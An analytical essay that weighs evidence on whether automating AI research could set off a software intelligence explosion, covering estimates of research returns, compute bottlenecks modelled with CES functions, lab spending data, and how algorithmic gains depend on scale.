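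Forethought then raised its estimate of $r$ for two reasons. First, developers can improve a model after its main training, for example by teaching it to use tools or making it run faster, and these gains multiply those from better training. Second, researchers also give models abilities that no earlier model had, which measures of efficiency partly miss. It thought each might raise $r$ by as much as a factor of two, and its best guess for $r$ was 1 to 4.

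All the historical data come from a time when researchers had growing computing power for experiments. Forethought lowered its range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before at the bottom of this range, and 29% less time at the top. The adjustments are informed guesses, and they are large enough to determine whether the doublings speed up or slow down.

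The computer vision estimate also concerns the compute needed to *train* a model, while the toy model depends on the compute needed to *run* one. Needing less compute for training does not necessarily mean more AI researchers. Developers can use the compute they save to train a more capable model, but the estimate does not measure how much more research that model would do.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

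Every estimate of $r$ needs a figure for algorithmic progress, which nobody observes directly. Researchers know how well a model performs and roughly how much compute went into it. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the compute, they attribute the tenfold saving to better algorithms, though some of it may come from cleaner data or more careful tuning. Economists measure productivity the same way, as the part of growth that more workers and machines don't explain. Both figures are residuals, so they depend on what else the calculation includes.

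One way to measure algorithmic progress is to track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score on a test. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Rougher measurements over shorter periods gave doubling times of four to six months for translation, four months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. However, efficiency on a narrow test may improve much faster than it does across the field as a whole.

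The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once and estimate how much performance improved for a given amount of compute and data. Epoch AI did this for language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that training efficiency doubled about every eight months, or grew about 2.8-fold a year. The 95% range for the doubling time was five to fourteen months, or growth of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The 700-fold gain on GPT-2 that Cunningham and colleagues report is equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year, close to Epoch's central estimate.

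The falling price of using AI gives a much higher estimate. Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, a tenfold improvement each year. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, so this overstates the contribution of algorithms. The training figure probably understates it, because it leaves out improvements made after the main training. Just one of these can help as much in a particular area as increasing training compute more than fivefold. Forethought chose a rate between the two and assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every six months, or quadruples each year.

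The choice of estimate for efficiency growth can decide which side of the threshold $r$ falls on. Suppose cumulative research effort doubles every six months, or twice a year. If efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, it doubles about 1.5 times a year, so $r$ is about 0.75. If it grows tenfold a year, $r$ is about 1.7.

Algorithmic progress may have no single correct rate. Some innovations save a large share of the compute in a huge model but very little in a small one, so the measured gain depends on the size of the models researchers compare. Any one figure for algorithmic efficiency is an average over many tasks and model sizes.

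### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on growth assumptions that nobody has justified. He argues against the *singularity hypothesis*, the hypothesis that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and bring about a fundamental break in human history. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives the timescale as years or months at most.

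He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so supporters usually assume faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth this fast would also have to continue over several orders of magnitude, and rapid growth often doesn't last. A famous extrapolation from 1960 showed world population reaching infinity in 2026. But population growth slowed, and the world now has a little over eight billion people.

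Diminishing returns are one of his five reasons for doubt. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. Research on drugs, crops and computer chips fits this description, and he sees no reason why AI should be an exception.

The toy model shows that progress in AI can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, as they do in other fields. In Thorstad's own example of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the transistor doublings by the researcher doublings gives an $r$ of about 5. Forethought reports similar values of $r$ for the cost of computing, about 7 over the long run and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. Dividing doublings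 this way can mislead, and chips did not do the research that improved them. But a field can have severe diminishing returns and still be far above the threshold for acceleration.

Other fields are far below it. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an $r$ of about 0.3. So we can't tell whether AI progress would accelerate just from the fact that ideas get harder to find. We also need to know how fast they get harder to find in AI research.

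Another of Thorstad's objections is harder to answer. He asks what it would mean for machine intelligence to have grown 33 million-fold in fifty years, as one version of the argument requires. The Jones model avoids this problem by measuring efficiency, which is different from intelligence. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might let a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers without making any of them smarter. Forethought counts a new ability as one doubling if it raises AI's intellectual output as much as doubling efficiency would. That definition is reasonable, but nobody has measured how often such doublings happen. Cunningham and colleagues point out that efficiency could accelerate without capability accelerating too, if capability were close to a ceiling.

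Thorstad does not claim that an explosion is impossible. He says that its supporters have the burden of proof, and he is right to say so in response to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen. But he also writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and the estimates of $r$ don't justify that much confidence, because they are uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. The history of other technologies is also a weaker guide than usual, because none of them could do their own research. The estimates give less support to his opponents' predictions of a gain of many orders of magnitude, since that would require $r$ to stay high throughout.

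### Why an acceleration would end

$r$ cannot stay high forever. A fixed set of chips can perform only so many operations per second, and some problems need a minimum number of operations whatever the method. For example, sorting a shuffled list of a million items by comparing two at a time takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons on average. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, comes within about 1% of that minimum, so eight decades of research since then could hardly have reduced the number. At a limit like this, $r$ is zero because extra research effort brings no improvement.

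Nobody knows how far AI is from its limits. Forethought argues that those limits are probably well above human level. Humans were the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, but that is no reason to think nothing could be cleverer. The first AI systems able to automate AI research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that much better learning methods exist. Like Sanders's estimates of running costs, this comparison relies on uncertain figures for the brain. Even if brains do learn more efficiently, researchers may not find a way to match them on chips.

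If there is a lot of room, an earlier AGI is more likely to take over the research while $r$ is still above 1, because people will have used up fewer of the easy improvements. New approaches can also bring $r$ back up for a while by opening a new supply of easy improvements, as the neural network may have done for Stockfish.

Once $r$ falls below 1, progress slows, but algorithms may already have improved a great deal. Suppose algorithmic efficiency takes a month to double the first time, and $r$ starts at 1.4 and falls by 0.1 with every doubling. The doublings get faster until the fifth and sixth, which take about 18 days each, and then they slow down. The tenth takes seven weeks, the twelfth nine months and the thirteenth almost four years. But the first ten doublings make the algorithms a thousand times more efficient in a little over eight months.

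## Can more thinking make up for a fixed supply of compute?

Twice as many AI researchers may not do twice as much research if they share the same chips. Researchers can rarely prove in advance that a change to a model will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the results. If each comparison takes a thousand chips for a week, a company with ten thousand chips can make ten comparisons a week, however many researchers it has. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, AI laboratories are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers.

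Automation would greatly increase the imbalance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough inference compute to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, provided that expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as today's systems. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The AI researchers could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early, which would help for a while. But once the experiments were as good as they could be, the number of chips would limit how many results they produced each week. If ideas also kept getting harder to find, each improvement would take more results, and progress would slow.

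### The ceiling on speed

Economists describe this kind of shortage with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute for experiments and $L$ is cognitive labour. All three are multiples of today's level, so each equals 1 now. The weight on compute is $\alpha$. At today's levels, 1% more compute raises the pace by $\alpha$%, and 1% more labour raises it by $(1-\alpha)$%. The parameter $\rho$ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, so an elasticity below 1 means a negative $\rho$.

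To find the ceiling, keep $K$ at 1 and let $L$ grow without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears, which leaves:

$$Y_{\max} = \alpha^{1/\rho}$$

With equal weights ($\alpha = 0.5$) and $\rho$ at −0.4, the ceiling is $2^{2.5}$, or about 5.7 times today's pace. At $\rho = 0$ the formula becomes $K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. With equal weights and fixed compute, the pace then rises with the square root of labour and has no ceiling. The table gives the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, for different amounts of labour:

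| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

A company would make a year's progress in eleven days at 32 times today's pace, and in six months at twice today's pace. Small differences in $\rho$ hardly matter while labour is only ten times more plentiful, but they matter a great deal after that.

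The ceilings also depend on $\alpha$, which Davidson treats as less important. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put compute's weight at about two thirds, based on its estimated share of research spending at leading laboratories. That weight lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 when $\rho$ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when $\rho$ is −0.2.

If research effort has a ceiling, progress can't keep accelerating forever, even if $r$, the returns to research, is well above 1. Near the ceiling, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, while each discovery still makes the next one harder, so progress starts to slow.

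Fixed compute weakens the feedback loop even at $\rho = 0$, where there is no ceiling. Better algorithms then increase only the labour part of research effort, so the condition for acceleration becomes $(1-\alpha)r > 1$, where $\alpha$ is compute's weight. If labour and compute have equal weights, $r$ has to exceed 2. If compute's weight is two thirds, $r$ has to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, below both thresholds. Forethought halved its range for $r$ to allow for fixed chips, which matches equal weights. A compute weight of two thirds would have lowered the range to about 0.3–1.3.

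### Evidence from factories

Epoch AI's researchers made the economic version of the objection in a passage quoted by Forethought. They knew of no good estimate of how well thinking can replace experiments in AI research, but inputs elsewhere in the economy are often hard to replace, and they thought this should inform expectations about AI. Their example was an estimate by Oberfield and Raval (2014) that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were similar, they argued, a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out after "less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

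An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6 times today's pace. Davidson did not know where "less than an order of magnitude" came from, but assumed the argument was based on this ceiling. He had heard that economists' estimates of $\rho$ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, that range puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

His first reply is that these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Economists use the CES function largely because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust a precise ceiling of 6, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is higher, because the true relationship could just as well flatten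 sooner than the formula predicts.

Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero for $\rho$, which gives some reason to expect a higher ceiling. Charles Jones, whose model of research appears above, suggested an explanation in 2003. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't use them well with its existing machines, but over the years people invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks instead of years. That would help only if there are good ways to do AI research with far fewer experiments per idea. Thinking faster would help the AIs find such methods if they exist.

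Davidson also mentions a thought experiment in which unlimited AIs replace experiments entirely by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning. He does not consider this feasible. It also fails when chips are scarce, because the AIs themselves run on chips, and reasoning through arithmetic uses far more computation than doing it directly.

### Smarter researchers

Manufacturing estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster at thinking. Davidson expects gains from cleverer or faster thinking to run into the compute limit less quickly. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median answer was six times faster. If they were imagining the same number of chips, this improvement alone would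 slightly exceed the ceiling of 5.7 from the manufacturing estimate, even without superhuman researchers or extra copies. However, the survey is weak evidence for such an important number because it rests on only eight guesses.

The guesses have a plausible mechanism behind them. Suppose a median researcher tries ten ideas to find one that works, and an excellent researcher tries two. With the same chips, the excellent researcher gets five times as many successes, as many as the median researcher would get with five times the compute. Better judgement can therefore raise the ceiling that a fixed supply of compute puts on progress. The gain runs out when nearly every experiment succeeds, though a brilliant researcher might still think of more valuable ideas.

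A commenter on Davidson's note made a similar point by imagining a company that has all of OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would probably progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps ten times more slowly. It would be a strange coincidence if faster and better thinking mattered that much up to the level of OpenAI's present staff and then almost stopped mattering.

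Davidson answered that a defender of the ceiling could accept the coincidence. The defender could argue that the slow thinkers couldn't keep their chips busy and would have no use for more. Real researchers constantly ask for more compute, which suggests that real labs are closer to the limit. Davidson still thought the imaginary company was probably the best argument against a low ceiling, because even slow thinkers could use extra chips to search automatically through many designs.

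Davidson bases his own estimate of $\rho$ on a judgement about the top speed of progress. He thinks it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. With equal weights, that puts $\rho$ between about −0.2 and 0. Usually one would infer the top speed from $\rho$, but Davidson infers $\rho$ from his guess about the top speed, so the formula adds no evidence for that guess. A sceptic can believe the top speed is lower, and Davidson acknowledges that this position deserves more exploration.

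### Cheaper experiments

The ceiling depends on the number of experiments staying fixed, but that number would grow as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many tests on models of a given ability. In the CES function, doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever the value of $\rho$. The ceiling therefore rises with efficiency, and the condition for acceleration goes back to $r > 1$. If this is right, it removes most of the economists' objection.

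Whether more thinking can make up for fixed compute depends on which experiments are most useful. Suppose a company learns most from tests that use 1% as much compute as its largest training run. When its algorithms become twice as efficient, it will probably use the gain to train a more capable model on the same chips. A 1% test then takes as much compute as before, so the company can run no more tests than before. Chan and colleagues note that efficiency gains do not remove the bottleneck in this case, because they make research and training more efficient in the same proportion.

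The company could instead temporarily stop making its models more capable. It would train equally capable models with less and less compute, and use the compute it saved to run more tests. That would give it a growing workforce of AI researchers, no more capable than before, which it could later use to develop a better model.

Davidson doubts that large tests limit progress in algorithms, citing history. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer tests near that size than it could ten years ago. Progress has not slowed, though it should have if such tests were essential.

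But the relevant number is how many tests a leading company can run, and that may not have fallen. As another commenter pointed out, a company whose models used to cost \$1 million and now cost \$100 million can still run 500 tests at a thousandth of full size for half the cost of one model. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments in 2024 also suggests that the company could run many tests. The historical argument therefore doesn't settle the question until someone establishes how small a useful test can be.

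### Several routes to better AI

In the CES function with a negative $\rho$, the scarcest input limits output. Davidson thinks AI research may instead have several routes to progress, only one of which has to work. Researchers could learn from very small experiments, design much better ones, improve scaffolding (the software around a finished model that lets it use tools and check its work), or use models to produce training data for the next models. Each route has its own $\rho$, and a company would put its AI researchers on whichever route made the best use of them.

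All of these routes need some compute, so they are not independent. To find out whether new scaffolding works, a company has to run the model on many tasks. Producing training data means running a model to generate attempts, checking them and then training on the good ones. So the number of routes matters less than how much compute the least demanding one needs.

Some useful research needs very little compute. An AI agent can rewrite a piece of training software and find out within minutes whether it runs faster. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that looks for better algorithms, has reduced the training time of a language model by 1%. But this kind of work soon reaches a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, so it can become at most twice as fast. Better ways for models to learn could bring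 much larger gains, but they are harder to test with little compute.

Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute probably would not stop an explosion early on, but might do so after labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that an explosion happens despite the shortage. He is a little too confident about the early stages. Chan and colleagues' estimates suggest that full automation could immediately bring a thousand times today's labour. With that much labour, progress would be 32 times as fast at $\rho = 0$ but only about ten times as fast at $\rho = -0.2$.

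### What past growth in compute can tell us

The commenter with the imaginary company also objected on historical grounds. Since AlexNet, the image-recognition system that began the deep learning boom in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million, while the number of people at the forefront of the field has grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If neither input could replace the other, one of them should have become a hard limit along the way.

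Suppose that the inputs are in balance today, with equal weights and a $\rho$ of −0.4, and that in 2012 there was 100 million times less compute and 1,000 times less labour. The formula then implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only 0.6%, which hardly anyone who worked in the field at the time would believe.

One answer is that prices changed too. Computation became far cheaper, while researchers became more expensive. Any company would respond by using more compute per researcher, unless the two were useful only in fixed proportions. A large rise in compute per researcher therefore does not prove that one can easily substitute for the other. Estimating how easily they substitute requires comparing the change in this ratio with the change in prices.

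That answer is correct about the ratio, but it does not explain why extra researchers were still useful in 2012. Davidson found the objection convincing against a model in which raw compute is the scarce input, and it moved him further towards a $\rho$ above −0.2. He thought it much weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. That number has grown far less than 100 million-fold and may even have fallen a little, so the past would be much less surprising under that model.

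### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used prices to make the comparison. They collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and compute that will do the research it wants. If $K$ is research compute, $H$ the number of staff, $w$ the wage and $r_c$ the price of compute, then:

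$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r_c} + \text{constant}$$

When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, the company uses about $\sigma$% more compute per researcher. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the extra quantity offsets the lower price and the split of the budget stays the same. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the extra quantity more than offsets the lower price, so compute's share of the budget grows. If $\sigma$ is below 1, compute's share shrinks.

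In their first version, the scarce input is raw compute. They estimate $\sigma$ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the underlying data. The larger error gives a 95% range of about 1.3 to 3.9. At 2.58, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute would lead a company to use about 380 times as much of it per researcher. Thinking and compute would replace each other easily, and a fixed supply of chips would not cap progress.

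In the second version, the scarce input is the number of experiments the size of the company's largest training runs, which Whitfill and Wu calculate by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate of $\sigma$ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when uncertainty in the data is included. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments. With the larger standard error, the upper end of the range is about 0.7.

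The results point in opposite directions because the price of compute fell while the price of a full-sized experiment rose. Suppose a calculation becomes ten times cheaper, but the largest training run needs a thousand times as many calculations. An experiment of that size now costs a hundred times as much. Over the period, the companies spent a falling share of their research budgets on wages. If compute is measured in calculations, they bought much more of something that was getting cheaper, which is what we would expect if it could replace researchers. If it is measured in full-sized experiments, they kept paying for something that was getting more expensive instead of hiring more people, which is what we would expect if researchers couldn't replace it.

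The first version fails one of its own checks. Adding the size of the training runs to the calculation should not change the estimate if raw compute is the right input, but it moves the elasticity from strongly positive to near zero. The first result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. Another method gives a $\sigma$ of 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1 rather than above it, and with equal weights it would imply a ceiling of about 325 times today's pace. The margin of error includes 1, so the estimate is also consistent with no ceiling.

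The second version has a worse problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two quantities whose relationship they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this could make their estimate badly wrong. The formula explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same training figures appear on both sides of the equation.

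The ratio may be far off. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute makes it nine to one instead of one to three. A commenter on the study pointed out that its method implies OpenAI used about \$30 million of research compute over 2023 and 2024, but the company spent at least \$1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Multiplying every figure by the same number leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, so the error matters only if it grew or shrank over the decade. It may have, because AI companies changed a great deal in that time.

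The staff and wage figures are rough too. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Financial statements give reliable wages only for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, so Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also treat all researchers as equally good, so they can't test Davidson's argument about smarter ones.

In most of their checks, such as leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind, the first estimate stays above 1 and the second stays near or below zero. The disagreement therefore comes from the choice of what to count rather than from a few unusual observations, and data on past spending may not settle that choice. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed.

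### An experiment inside a laboratory

A company could measure the effect directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both labour and experimental compute. The allocation has to be random because companies normally tend to give the most promising projects the most of both, which makes it impossible to tell whether the projects succeeded because of their resources or their promise.

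In a simple experiment, dozens of teams would work for a few months on the same problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a fixed score. Some would get extra labour, some extra chips, some both and some neither. If extra labour helped almost as much without extra chips as with them, chips would not be much of a bottleneck.

The value of $\rho$ matters much more for large increases in labour than for small ones. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour speeds up progress by 33% if $\rho$ is −1, 38% if it is −0.4, 40% if it is −0.2 and 41% if it is 0. No realistic experiment could tell the last three apart. A hundredfold increase would speed up progress by factors of 2, 4, 6 and 10 for the same values of $\rho$, which are much easier to distinguish.

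Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in the experiment as a cheaper substitute for human labour. This would also make the experiment far more informative, because a company can give a team a hundred times as many AI agents but not a hundred times as many good human researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had already grown 100-fold in six months. That was not an experiment, because the company chose where to use the agents and its models were improving at the same time.

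Cunningham and colleagues propose the even cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would help to estimate $\alpha$, which matters because the ceilings depend heavily on it. They would reveal little about $\rho$, for the same reason that a doubling experiment would reveal little about it.

If a company runs a hundred times as many AI agents and they achieve little, they may have run out of chips or good ideas. The company could find out which by giving some of the stalled teams more chips. If those teams start to make progress again, compute was holding them back. A trial of a few months could still miss the slower gains from reorganising research that Jones described, and teams would have to keep their discoveries to themselves until it ended.

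The company would also have to check that the winning improvements still work in its largest models. Otherwise it would learn only how well thinking replaces small experiments, and the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates would remain. Ho and Whitfill point out that a full-scale test needs enough compute for a full training run, which only a few organisations have.

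## Do new algorithms have to be tested at large scale?

How much a fixed supply of compute slows research depends largely on how small a useful test can be. Suppose a company uses a tenth of its yearly research compute on one final training run and the rest on experiments, which is enough for nine experiments the size of the final run. If ideas that work in a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute also work in the full-sized one, the company can test 90,000 ideas a year, or about 250 a day. If tests have to be a tenth of full size, it can run only 90 a year, and a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates reflect the same distinction, with thinking able to replace raw compute in one but not full-sized experiments in the other.

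### How the transformer's advantage grows

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing two designs for language models. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard design before 2017, processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes each word using the earlier words directly.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for Epoch AI's estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as how it tracks word order, the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers in a workable range, or the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the model during training. They then measured how much compute each version needed to predict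 text equally well. Most of these changes improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, came to 21.7-fold, but the combined changes improved efficiency only 7.9-fold.

That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained both designs at a range of sizes. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by modern standards. Every language model has some error that no amount of training removes. Above that floor, the transformer's error fell in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$, where $C$ is training compute, and the LSTM's fell in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$. To match an LSTM trained with compute $C$, a transformer therefore needs an amount proportional to

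$$C^{0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.72}$$

The transformer's advantage is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it grows in proportion to $C^{0.28}$ and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The advantage was about eightfold at one level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one, and the trend implies about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake. The Kaplan scaling laws, published in 2020, led developers to put most of their extra compute into bigger models. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 showed that the amount of training data should grow just as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of switching from the Chinchilla formula, assuming that developers had followed each recipe in turn. Their full account for 2023 is:

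| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | Calculation |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | Small experiments and earlier studies |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The total is 11.7 doublings of efficiency, and 88% of them come from the first two rows. On models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the same inventions improve efficiency about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. If research effort doubles twice a year, as in the rough calculation above, a 1.3-fold yearly gain implies an $r$ of about 0.2, compared with 0.75 for Epoch's central estimate.

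The numbers are much less certain than the pattern. The experiments reached roughly 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure extrapolates to about 100,000 times that much compute. Even with the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, the total would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller and almost 36,000-fold if it were 25% larger. The LSTM may also have been at an unfair disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and nobody has put that much work into LSTMs.

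*Mixture-of-experts* models may make the pattern stronger. They contain many specialised parts, or "experts", and use only a few of them for each word, so a very large model needs no more computation per word than a much smaller one. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant twofold gain from earlier studies instead of testing this design. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by James Tillman, cites estimates from two other studies of a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

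### Measured progress without new ideas

If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, efficiency can appear to improve every year without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company adopted a transformer with mixture-of-experts, never changed its algorithm, and kept buying more compute at the historical rate, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer would not grow, because they take that gain to be twofold at every scale.

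With a fixed stock of chips, this kind of progress would stop. But a new invention as important as the transformer would bring its full gain at large scale at once, because the company would already have the compute to use it. A software intelligence explosion would therefore depend on how often AI researchers could make such inventions. There are few examples so far, and by this account one new design and one corrected mistake produced most of a decade's progress.

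### When algorithms outrun compute

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping. Researchers usually assume that capability, $C$, equals algorithmic efficiency, $A$, multiplied by training compute, $T$. The toy model replaces that with:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms raise capability only while $A$ is below $T$. Beyond that point, the company does not have enough compute to use them, and capability stalls at $T^2$. For example:

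| $A$ | $T$ | Usual model, $A \times T$ | Toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 200,000,000 | 40,000 |

In the third row, AI researchers have made the algorithms 10,000 times better than in the second row, but the models are no more capable. The feedback loop stops, however high $r$ is, because better algorithms no longer produce better researchers. In the last row, the company doubles its compute and capability quadruples. A stalled software explosion could therefore leave a stock of unused algorithms that would make the next chips unusually valuable.

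In the LSTM experiments, the transformer outperformed the LSTM at equal compute throughout the range tested, but its advantage was smaller with less compute. This is a much weaker dependence on scale than the hard limit above.

### Why researchers found methods that need scale

Algorithms may help large models more than small ones because researchers were looking for algorithms with that property. Companies expected to have several times more compute each year, so they had good reason to prefer methods that would improve with it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody had much incentive to search for algorithms that needed more compute than anyone had, and nobody could have tested them. That would explain why discoveries kept pace with hardware. Economists use the term *directed technical change* for the way the scarcity or abundance of resources influences what people invent.

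If this is right, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for different algorithms. University laboratories, which have little compute, already do this to some extent. The 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ operations would then be smaller than what is possible at that scale. Developers of notable models had little reason to improve models that small, since by 2023 they were typically using about a million times more compute.

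The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a partial test, because export controls limited its access to the best chips. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million, on more powerful chips. Scarcity seems to have encouraged efficiency. But DeepSeek's most valuable methods, including mixture-of-experts, work best at large scale, so the case doesn't show that a company could make similar gains with small models.

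Past dependence on scale also doesn't settle how a future explosion would go. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that each increase in compute let researchers pick the easy improvements at a new scale, and that these would run out if hardware were fixed. Tillman agrees that this is a reason to expect slower progress, but adds that larger models might open up new kinds of algorithms, which would make past rates of discovery a weaker guide to what AI researchers would find. An explosion that began when training runs used 10³² operations might have many more algorithms to discover than one that began at 10²⁷. This possibility makes the future less certain, but there is no evidence yet that those algorithms exist.

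### Finding large-scale methods with small tests

An algorithm that is most valuable in large models can still show a benefit in small ones. Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, sorts algorithms by whether their benefits appear at small scale. His team tested several on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the original's size. Three methods that help at every scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain in efficiency. From the literature, he estimates the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and he attributes perhaps 99% of all past gains to methods that depend on compute. His own figures suggest a lower share, since if the transformer gave 50-fold and the other methods 3.5-fold, the transformer supplied about three quarters of the doublings.

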